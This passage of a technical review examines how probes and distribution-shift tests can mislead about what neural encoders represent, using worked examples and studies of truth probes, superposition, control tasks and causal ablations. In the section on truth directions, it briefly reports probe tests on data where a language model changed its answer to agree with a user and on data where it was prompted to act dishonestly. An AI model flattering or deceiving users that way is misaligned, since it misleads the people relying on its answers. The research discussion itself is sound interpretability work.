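A probe that relies on a shortcut can still do well on shifted data if the shift preserves the relation the shortcut depends on. If a probe for size counts pixels, testing it on larger figures will not reveal this, because pixel count still rises with size. Similarly, new cooling rates leave the relation between pressure and energy unchanged, so testing on them cannot show whether a probe decodes energy or just adds up the pressure.

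Some shifts also reduce probe performance on the same encoder much more than others. When Kutluozen and colleagues held out half of the combinations of two factors on three standard data sets, the $R^2$ of probes on DINOv3 changed by at most about 0.01. Across drawing styles, $R^2$ fell from 0.91 to 0.31 at best, even after recalibration.

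## Why a probe can fail although the variable is encoded

A failed transfer test is evidence against the encoder only if premise 3 holds, meaning that a probe fitted to a readable variable still works after the shift. Curved encodings and changes of scale can make that premise false, but a probe can also fail when the encoding is linear and stays the same in the new conditions.

### A clean shortcut and a noisy encoding

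Suppose the designed variable $z$ and a shortcut $s$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The encoder has two activations,

$$h_1 = z + e, \qquad h_2 = s,$$

where $e$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first activation encodes $z$ in the same way whatever happens to $s$. Least squares picks the weights that minimize the average of $(z - w_1h_1 - w_2h_2)^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

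$$(1+\sigma^2)\,w_1 + \rho\,w_2 = 1, \qquad \rho\,w_1 + w_2 = \rho,$$

and the solution is

$$w_1 = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The shortcut leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variable's variance unexplained. If the encoding has no noise, its weight $w_1$ is 1 and the shortcut's weight is 0. As the noise grows, $w_1$ falls and the shortcut's weight rises. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the weights are 0.16 on the noisy encoding and 0.76 on the shortcut, and $R^2$ is 0.84.

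If $z$ and $s$ become independent while the encoder stays the same, the probe's error is $0.84z - 0.16e - 0.76s$, with a variance of about 1.30, so $R^2$ is −0.30. Rescaling the predictions barely helps, because their correlation with $z$ is only 0.20. But a probe refitted on the new data puts a weight of 0.5 on $h_1$ and none on $h_2$, and reaches an $R^2$ of 0.5.

More training data would not prevent this failure, because these weights are already optimal for the old conditions. In the max-margin example of Kumar and colleagues, the probe gave weight to a correlate that did not improve its accuracy. Here the shortcut raises $R^2$ from 0.5 to 0.84, so an experimenter who chose between the two probes by in-distribution score would pick the one that fails.

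The encoder has recovered $z$ only partly, since half the variance of $h_1$ is noise, but this is equally true before and after the shift. The drop from 0.84 to −0.30 wrongly suggests that something was lost.

### Concepts in superposition

Other features that the encoder represents can act as noise of this kind. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has activations. They write the activations as $y = Wz$, where $z$ lists the values of all the concepts and each column of $W$ is the vector for one concept. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation and distinguish it from linear accessibility, which requires that a linear probe can read each concept back. If $a_j$ is the vector for concept $j$, a probe $b_i$ for concept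 $i$ outputs

$$b_i \cdot y = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. A probe works everywhere only if this sum stays small for every set of concepts that can occur together. But the probe can fit its training data even if concepts that never appear there alongside concept $i$ would cause large interference.

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Let their vectors be 120° apart:

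$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

At most two concepts are active at once, with values between 0 and 1, and the probe must classify whether $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. The training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The probe $b = (1, 1/\sqrt3)$ outputs $z_1 - z_3$. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every training example correctly, because $z_3$ is 0 whenever concept 1 is active. When concepts 1 and 3 occur together, $z_3$ lowers the score. If their values are independent and uniform, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which $z_1$ exceeds 0.5, and its accuracy is 62.5%.

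No linear probe is right on all the pairs. The best compromise is 87.5% accurate on both the old pair that includes concept 1 and the new one. Yet the activations determine all three values. The three vectors divide the plane into three wedges, one for each pair of concepts, so a decoder can first identify which wedge an activation lies in and then solve for the two values.

Sparse coding extends this idea to many concepts. For each input it searches for a combination of few concept vectors that reproduces the activations, usually by minimizing

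$$\tfrac12\|y - Wh\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

over candidate lists of concept values $h$. The second term penalizes lists with many active concepts.

#### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

If at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from roughly $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$ dimensions in the worst case, and that about $k^2\log m$ are enough. For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. They note that a typical hidden size for a language model, 4,096, lies in between. These figures are only a rough guide because they leave out constant factors.

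The square comes from the worst case. If all the active concepts interfere in the same direction, each may contribute at most $\epsilon/k$ to keep the total error below $\epsilon$, and making $m$ vectors that close to perpendicular takes about $k^2\log m/\epsilon^2$ dimensions. Usually some of the interference cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that if the vectors point in random directions and the activations contain no other noise,

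$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

dimensions are enough to read every concept to within $\epsilon$ on a given input, with probability $1-\delta$. For the same million concepts, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, this comes to about 15,300. An experimenter who wants to read only one concept can drop $m$ from the formula, which leaves about 4,200. So a hidden size of 4,096 does not rule out a good linear probe for a particular variable, if occasional errors are acceptable.

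Trained networks don't place their concepts at random, however. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The networks gave related words similar vectors, so "December" in a passage helped to reconstruct "Christmas". This happened most under tight compression or weight decay. Such interference helps as long as the same words occur together, and Prieto and colleagues note that it is less suitable when the correlations in the test data differ. A probe for "Christmas" could then do worse on passages about Christmas in July because of the encoder's geometry as well as the probe's fit.

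#### The sparse-coding experiment

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. The target concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the other half in the test data. When the researchers supplied the true concept vectors, sparse coding followed by a simple classifier trained only on the first set of combinations got about 97% of the test labels right, whatever the number of concepts. Whether the same activations pass or fail the test can therefore depend on how the experimenter reads them.

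The results were much weaker without the true vectors. An algorithm that learned the vectors from the activations alone reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more concepts, it often learned the wrong vectors and did worse than the probe. Sparse autoencoders, which learn the vectors together with a fast network for estimating the concept values, did no better than probing the activations directly. Replacing that network with proper sparse coding on the same learned vectors hardly helped, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is learning the vectors (the "dictionary").

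The failed probe correctly indicates that the variable is not readable from these activations, since readability requires a single linear read-out. It would be wrong to infer that the variable is absent. Sparse coding infers the concept values without using labels, so its success is hard to attribute to a powerful decoder memorizing them. It is less clear whether a network could use such a code itself. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out this type of iterative decoding, but the proof does not show that they do.

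Nobody has yet shown that superposition explains failed transfer in a real language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran sparse coding on activations from two such models. On Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for linear probes. Those tests used only in-distribution data, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts.

### Scores below chance

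A score far below chance, like that of the colour-reading probe on the reversed test, means the probe's output still tracks the variable, but in the wrong direction. The same happens in the least-squares example if the correlation between $z$ and $s$ changes from 0.9 to −0.9. The old probe's predictions then have a correlation of −0.82 with the true values, although the encoding of $z$ has not changed.

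In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers, to separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

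Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions in the activations. A general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". A reversing direction also separates them, but its sign flips in negated statements, as it would if it represented only whether the city and the country belong together. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in deeper layers the general direction explained more. The reversing direction is an interaction between truth and negation, and when it outweighs the general direction, the cosine $\alpha$ between the two conditions becomes negative.

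The failed test correctly showed that the early probes relied on something that agrees with truth only in affirmative statements. But concluding that these layers had no general truth direction would have been wrong, because a weak one already existed at layer 7.

The choice of layer also matters when comparing models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran the affirmative-to-negated test on one layer of each of eight Llama models, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and passed on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the probes. They may be right, but if probe results can change from inverted to successful within a few layers of one model, a failure at a single layer of Llama-2-7B doesn't show what its other layers represent.

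#### An inverted map in the hippocampus

Probes trained on recordings from the human brain have even scored below chance. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who steered an avatar around a screen to catch fleeing prey. On many trials, the patient chose which of two prey to chase. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell whether the avatar was on the left or the right from the neurons' responses to its position. The classifier was 73% accurate when applied to responses to the chosen prey, but 32% accurate for the unchosen prey. A classifier trained on the chosen prey was only 26% accurate for the unchosen prey.

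Chericoni and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that the same neurons carry a map of the unchosen prey's position with left and right swapped. In support, they found that a linear transformation of the map for one prey predicted the map for the other with an $R^2$ of 0.85 on held-out positions. Reversing the classifier's answers would give accuracies of 68% and 74%, but this, like recalibration, needs labels from the new condition.

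Both scores were significantly lower than scores for shuffled labels. Shuffling labels is a weaker control than moving whole conditions to random positions, as Bernardi and colleagues did. Two unrelated codes can happen to point in somewhat opposite directions, and if the responses contain little noise, even a slight opposition gives a score well below chance. The inversion is a plausible reading of these data, and a random-geometry baseline would strengthen it.

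### One truth direction or many

Truth probes also fail between subjects and tasks, and researchers disagree about what to conclude. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded that the directions are specific to each task. They trained probes to predict whether the language model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had answered a question correctly, using seven data sets that ranged from general knowledge to biology and arithmetic. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between the two sets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred badly.

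Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object to that kind of inference in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, because a general direction may exist even if training on one domain doesn't find it. They probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one of these worked on the others, but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on two further data sets. In the first, the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted a true statement as the lie because it went against what the user expected. A probe trained on the second set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds.

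Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on one. So poor transfer, even below chance, doesn't rule out a direction that works for every domain. In the pretence data the labels run against literal truth, so a probe that had learned to detect literal falsehood there would get ordinary statements backwards, which could help explain the 0.28.

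Ying and colleagues then removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes still worked on their own domain, but their accuracy fell to near chance on the others. A probe trained on one domain can therefore mix general and domain-specific directions, and its training data provides no basis for choosing between them.

#### How cheap is a shared direction?

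A joint probe's success is weaker evidence of a common variable than it may seem. Let $u_i$ be the vector from the average false statement to the average true one in domain $i$, and suppose that these vectors are perpendicular, so the domains share nothing. The sum $w = \sum_i u_i$ still satisfies

$$w \cdot u_i = \|u_i\|^2 > 0$$

in every domain, so it ranks true above false everywhere, provided the scatter is small. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility themselves. When they shifted a smaller model's activations along the specific directions, most of them slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, and the general direction slightly weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones that do the actual work. The steering effects were small, though, and the test used only factual questions, which favours the factual directions.

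The results of Azizian and colleagues look much like the perpendicular case. A probe trained on all seven tasks performed only slightly worse than the specialized probes, and about as well as a probe made by simply adding their weights. Testing whether the tasks have something in common requires leaving one out of training. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. It also stayed below the specialized probe's when they fitted a combination of the other six probes to labels from the seventh task.

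The ordinary cosine between probes predicted transfer less well ($R^2 = 0.56$) than a cosine that weights each direction by the variance of the test data ($R^2 = 0.98$). Ying and colleagues point out that a probe's weights along directions in which the activations barely vary change its cosine with other probes but have almost no effect on its predictions.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one labels a model's answers as correct or incorrect and the other mostly labels statements as true or false. They agree on the point that matters for premise 3, which is that a probe trained on one domain can fail on another even though a single linear read-out works on both domains.

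### Failure without a spurious feature

Some features are relevant to the variable but don't generalize under a distribution shift. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared ordinary probes on the language model Gemma-2-9B with probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder. Under shifts such as translating the text, the sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than the ordinary ones. The researchers considered whether the probes used spurious features or the relevant features themselves did not generalize.

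They took three tasks on which these probes transferred badly, selected the eight features that best separated the classes, and had a language model rank the features by relevance, using short, automatically generated descriptions of them. Dropping the low-ranked features raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. On the third task, the probe seemed to need all eight features.

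One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature's AUROC was 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French. It responded strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Nothing about this feature was spurious in the English data. One could fairly call the English wording a shortcut for the idea of a living room only if the experimenter meant the variable to be the phrase's meaning rather than the phrase itself.

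This evidence is limited because it comes from three tasks, relies on a language model to judge relevance, and concerns sparse-autoencoder probes. Still, it shows that an experimenter can't assume a shortcut whenever a score drops.

### Diagnosing a failure with four scores

The drop from old to new conditions is the difference between two scores of the same probe. Training a second probe on the new conditions and testing it on both old and new gives two more scores. In the table, "old → new" means trained on the old conditions and tested on the new ones.

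| Old → old | Old → new | New → new | New → old | What it implies about the probes | What it implies about the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | Both fits found a read-out that works in both conditions | One linear read-out serves both |
| High | Low | High | High | The old probe relied on something specific to the old conditions | One linear read-out serves both |
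| High | Low | High | Low | Each fit found a read-out that works only in its own conditions | Readable in each condition, perhaps not by one read-out |
| High | Below chance | High | Below chance | Each probe's output reverses in the other conditions | The code has changed sign, or a correlate has |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Refitting does not help | Not linearly readable in the new conditions, but possibly present in another code |

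The least-squares example belongs in the second row. Its four scores are 0.84, −0.30, 0.50 and 0.50, so only the probe with the lower score on its own data transfers. The three-concept example belongs in the third row. A probe trained on the new pair scores 100% on that pair and 62.5% on the old one, and the original probe shows the same pattern with the pairs swapped.

In the third and fourth rows, the experimenter needs another probe, trained on the old and new conditions together. If it does as well as the separate probes, one linear read-out works for both sets of conditions, although it may be a sum of unrelated directions. If it does clearly worse, as in the three-concept example, the conditions need different read-outs or a nonlinear one.

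Three of the scores are often not enough for a diagnosis. Poulis and colleagues trained a truth probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. Its AUROC on lists of five cities was 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the longer lists do contain a readable truth signal. Testing this second probe on the shorter lists would distinguish between the second row and the third.

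The second probe can learn another shortcut if one holds in the new conditions, so the variable should be independent there of every correlate the experimenter can control. If the old probe does better on the new conditions than the new probe, the new training set is probably too small. Refitting also gives a probe another chance to decode the variable from rich random features, so each refitted score needs its own random-initialization baseline. Truth probes beat this baseline easily. When Bao and colleagues randomized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

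del Rio, Hurtado and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Generalization on Memory-Based Methods in Continual Learning*, carried out much of this diagnosis on an image network. Their pictures showed ten characters in ten fonts, and the network learned to name the font. They held out one font for each character. A linear probe for font, fitted to the frozen network on the old combinations, did much worse on the held-out ones. A probe fitted to old and new combinations together did well on both. del Rio and colleagues conclude that the representation contains what the task needs and that the fault lies in the classifier.

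Another result complicates that conclusion. A probe trained on both sets could also identify the exact combination of font and character almost perfectly, even for the held-out combinations. The representation is evidently rich enough for a probe to learn each of the ten new combinations as a separate case, without any direction for font that holds across characters. Fitting the joint probe on the old combinations and seven of the new ones, then testing it on the other three, would show whether it uses such a direction or has learned each combination separately.

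## Why a probe can pass on new data although the variable is not recovered

A pass on shifted data is evidence of recovery only if premise 2 holds, meaning the shift broke every shortcut the probe could have used. An experimenter can deliberately break only the shortcuts she has thought of. A probe can also pass without any shortcut if the probe, rather than the model, computes the variable from activations that contain little more than the raw input.

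### A shortcut that survives the shift

Suppose a shape probe is trained on red squares and blue circles. The experimenter suspects that it relies on colour, so she tests it on pictures in which colour and shape are independent. The probe classifies every picture correctly, which rules out colour.

But all her figures are between 20 and 25 pixels wide. A square of width $w$ has an outline of length $4w$, and a circle has one of length $\pi w$, so the squares' outlines are 80 to 100 pixels long and the circles' are 63 to 79. A probe that reads outline length, with a threshold just above 79, passes the colour test perfectly.

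Testing on figures between 20 and 40 pixels wide would expose this probe. It would still label every square correctly but would mistake most of the larger circles for squares, for an accuracy of about 63%. The experimenter could instead pair each circle with a slightly narrower square that has the same outline length, but the circle would then cover 27% more pixels than the square, so a probe that counts pixels could pass.

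Varying the size widely breaks both shortcuts, but the ratio of a figure's area to the square of its outline length still separates squares from circles. It is $1/16 \approx 0.063$ for every square and $1/(4\pi) \approx 0.080$ for every circle. A probe that reads this ratio is right on every picture the program can draw, so no test on these pictures can distinguish the ratio from shape. The experimenter would have to add another figure, such as a regular octagon, which has corners like a square but a ratio of about 0.075, closer to a circle's.

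### Counting the variables that remain

Even if the experimenter knows every factor in her world, many variables can fit the probe's training data. For example, a grid of four shapes and four colours has 16 cells, and the designed variable might be whether a shape has corners, which is true of two of the shapes. A binary variable assigns yes or no to each cell, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible variables. If the probe's training data cover 12 cells, $2^4 = 16$ of these variables agree with all the labels, because each of the other four cells can be either yes or no.

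Each held-out cell that the probe gets right halves that number. A pass on three of the four leaves two variables, the designed one and one that differs from it only in the untested cell. A pass on the last cell leaves only the designed variable if nothing except shape and colour can vary. But if the program can also draw small figures and the experimenter used only large ones, the full grid has 32 cells. A perfect score on all 16 large figures then leaves 65,536 variables that differ only on the small ones.

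A linear probe can't produce all of these variables from every encoder. Suppose the representation is additive, with an independent vector for each shape and each colour, and the four held-out cells include each shape and each colour once. The probe's score is then one number for the shape plus one for the colour. If red squares and blue triangles are held out, their scores have the same sum as the scores of blue squares and red triangles. The training data make that sum positive, so the probe can't get both held-out cells wrong. Such constraints reduce the 16 variables to 9, but two variables remain after the probe passes on any three held-out cells.

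### When the probe computes the variable

A probe can also pass falsely when it does most of the computing itself and the encoder contributes little. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They fitted probes to the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and fitted the same kind of probe to predict that tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

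| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe can learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as the real ones. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

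Testing a probe on random labels doesn't fully isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that predicted random tags with 74% accuracy, although its other tests indicated that this probe was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a representation holds no information about random labels. When a tag is attached to a word, a probe can easily look it up from any representation that identifies the word.

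Control tasks also add little to a transfer test. They detect probes that have memorized a tag for each word, but a test on new words already does this, because the memorized tags don't cover those words. Neither check detects a probe that has learned a general rule for computing the variable from the input.

Experimenters have since adapted control tasks to test for particular shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control,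 by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

In the world of squares and circles, the experimenter would control for colour by shuffling the shape labels among pictures of the same colour. If colour matches shape in 95% of the pictures, a probe fitted to the shuffled labels can still score 95% by reading colour, so a shape probe that scores no higher gives no evidence that the model encodes anything beyond colour. This control works only for a shortcut that the experimenter has already identified, so it would have missed outline length.

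#### Baselines under the same shift

A more direct check is to compare a probe on the encoder's activations with a probe on its input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) counts a world model as learned only if it can't be computed from the input by a function as simple as the one that reads it from the activations. For a variable that a linear probe can read from the activations, this means that a linear probe on the raw input must fail.

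A network's input can easily contain the latent variable already. Suppose a network receives a series of single measurements of a system with $n$ dimensions. Floris Takens proved that $2n+1$ successive measurements usually contain a smoothly distorted copy of the system's full state, so finding such a copy inside the network is not evidence that the network constructed it.

The input and the activations often differ greatly in size, so the probes trained on them have different numbers of weights. In that case, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest replacing the encoder with a random function that has the same number of outputs. A randomly initialized copy of the encoder does much the same and keeps the architecture. It should also be as wide as the trained encoder, because at large widths probes on random networks do about as well as probes on trained ones.

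Both baselines should be tested under the same shift as the encoder. A raw-input probe that scores badly on familiar data may get only slightly worse under the shift, while the encoder's probe gets much worse. Shuffled labels are a weaker control. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a shuffled-target control trained without a world model. An error below 100% shows that the activations help predict the variable, but the raw input might help just as much.

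### Changing the rules of a grid world

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, designed a baseline for variables that follow from a sequence of events. They trained a 350-million-parameter language model on a million short programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Each example gave the starting grid, the final grid and the actions between them, such as "move" and "turn right". The intermediate grids never appeared in the text. The variables were the robot's position and direction after each action, and whether it was then facing a rock.

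A probe that can read the starting grid and the actions could compute some of this by itself. To measure how much, Jin and Rinard invented a second language in which the same words have different meanings: "turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move forward, and "move" makes it turn right. They then fitted new probes to the same activations, using labels computed under the changed meanings.

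Write $A(M, M')$ for the accuracy when the language model trained on rules $M$ and the probe on rules $M'$. The quantity of interest is how much accuracy would be lost if the language model had learned the false rules instead, $A(M,M) - A(M',M)$. Measuring it directly would mean training a second language model. But if the baseline satisfies

$$A(M,M') \ge A(M',M),$$

then

$$A(M,M) - A(M,M') \le A(M,M) - A(M',M).$$

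The left side needs only a second probe, and it can't overstate the language model's contribution. Permuting the meanings of three actions satisfies the condition because neither language is harder than the other. (The full definition of a valid baseline adds a similar condition, which makes the result hold in both directions.)

Jin and Rinard also tested whether probes transfer between two kinds of state. Some states had served as final grids in the language model's training data, because they came after about as many actions as a training program has. Others came earlier or later and had never appeared in the training data at that step. Jin and Rinard fitted probes to each kind separately and tested them on both. By the end of training, the true meanings gave higher accuracy than the false ones in every case, including transfer.

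The corrected scores were much smaller than the raw ones. These are approximate results for probes fitted and tested on the same kind of state:

| States | Probe | Raw accuracy | Accuracy above false-rule baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen as final grids | One hidden layer | 48% | 12 points |
| Seen as final grids | Two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points |
| Never seen | One hidden layer | 52% | 4 points |
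| Never seen | Two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points |

With two hidden layers, the probe for unseen states would score about 51% even on rules the language model had never encountered. The raw scores suggest the model represents unseen states better than seen ones, but the corrected scores suggest the reverse.

The result depends on the baseline. When the false language only swapped left and right, the difference was roughly zero. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the similarity of the labels, because the swap usually just mirrors the robot's path. They treat one positive result from a valid baseline as sufficient and don't count a null result against the model. That is reasonable if the baseline is fixed in advance, but trying many baselines and reporting the best would make a positive result by chance more likely.

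This method suits variables that a program computes by rules the experimenter can change. It has no obvious equivalent for shape, because if the experimenter swapped the labels "square" and "circle", a probe could reverse its weights and get the same score.

### Variables that a model encodes but does not use

If a model must use a variable to count as having recovered it, a probe can give a false pass even when the encoder represents the variable perfectly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on correctly nested strings with 20 types of bracket. Predicting a closing bracket requires the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open. A linear probe decoded this type with 100% accuracy on familiar, longer and more deeply nested strings.

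Yet removing the probe's direction did little harm. The network depended instead on its attention from the closing bracket's position to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the harder versions of the task, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. The transfer test had correctly identified a variable that the network uses, but the network did not use it mainly through the probe's direction.

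Sharma and colleagues also probed for nesting depth and for the distance between brackets. Removing the two main directions for distance had no effect, whereas removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 0.2. The network did use these variables to some extent, though, because attention to the correct bracket fell by about 0.8 when the corresponding components were removed from the calculation that directs attention. One possible reason for the difference is that the probes read the output of the last block, after all attention has been computed. An intervention may therefore have no effect because it was made in the wrong place.

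Other networks also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. In transformers that count objects in pictures, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could read the count accurately from the final layer's object tokens, but those tokens had no effect on the answer. Object tokens in middle layers affected the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that removing probe directions from networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku had effects that were weak or comparable to those of random controls.

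Models with nearly the same probe scores can also perform very differently. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four models that plan actions in a simulated task called PushT. Linear probes recovered the state of the world with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90 from all four, but the models' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

#### The right latents and the wrong function

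A model may recover a variable, use it, and still predict badly on new data. *Does Learning the Right Latent Variables Necessarily Improve In-Context Learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers that receive a few solved examples of a task and then answer a new query. In linear regression, for instance, every answer is $y = z \cdot x$, and the hidden weights $z$ differ from task to task.

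An ordinary transformer can compare the query with the examples directly, without ever computing $z$. The researchers built a second version that compresses the examples into a short vector and has a separate network that receives only this vector and the query. On most tasks, a linear probe could read the true latents from the vector accurately, and much better than from the examples themselves. The exceptions were complex nonlinear regression, where the latents are hard to infer, and classification, where more examples are needed.

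In the regression and classification tests, the researchers shifted only the queries, drawing them from a distribution three times as wide as in training. All the models did much worse on regression, and the version with the compressed vector did no better than the others. Both versions did fairly well on classification and on reasoning tasks with new combinations of latents. When the researchers replaced the second network with the true function, such as $z \cdot x$, the drop in performance largely disappeared on most tasks, though not on nonlinear regression.

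Mittal and colleagues could also edit the compressed vector to produce the predictions that would be correct for a different task. These models therefore meet a fairly demanding standard for using the latents on familiar data. But they lack a function that applies the latents correctly to distant queries, and a probe for the latents can't detect that.

### Simplified accounts of a model

A probe direction is often part of a larger explanation of how a network works, and such explanations can fail outside familiar data too. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) replaced parts of bracket-predicting transformers with simpler versions. Keeping only four dimensions of the vectors that determine attention left nearly all predictions unchanged on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original network was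 almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

Another simplification made each position attend only to its highest-scoring symbol. The simplified network matched the original on new structures of any length, but not on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate. An explanation can therefore hold under one kind of distribution shift and fail under another, and it can make a network look more accurate than it is.

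Later work by Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested which internal features predict whether a language model will answer correctly on new data. Their main method copies the activations that carry a known causal variable into other prompts and checks whether the answer changes as it should. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay within a range. The AUROC of a probe on the last symbol of the prompt fell from 0.96 on familiar prompts to 0.63 when the currency format changed, while that of the causal method fell from 0.91 to 0.86. The causal method was the best on 8 of 10 shifts, although it needs a good account of how the model solves the task.

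Causal tests on familiar data can also mislead. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in their 270 bracket classifiers, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on new strings often changed substantially. The two effects correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues therefore treat an ablation with no effect as weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, because a network may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data and fail elsewhere.

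### How much a pass or a failure should count

Since both passes and failures can mislead, the useful question is how far each result should change an experimenter's confidence. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{recovered} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{not recovered} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{recovered})}{P(\text{not recovered})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{recovered})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not recovered})}.$$

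The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The rates in this table are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Result | Rate if recovered | Rate if not recovered | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on shifted data | 70% | 10% | Multiplied by 7 |
| Failure on shifted data | 30% | 90% | Divided by 3 |
| Pass on familiar data | 95% | 60% | Multiplied by about 1.6 |
| Failure on familiar data | 5% | 40% | Divided by 8 |

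With these figures, passing on shifted data is much stronger evidence of recovery. Starting from even odds, a pass on shifted data raises the probability of recovery to about 88%, compared with 61% for a pass on familiar data. But failure on familiar data is stronger evidence against recovery than failure only after a shift, because many good encoders would fail on shifted data.

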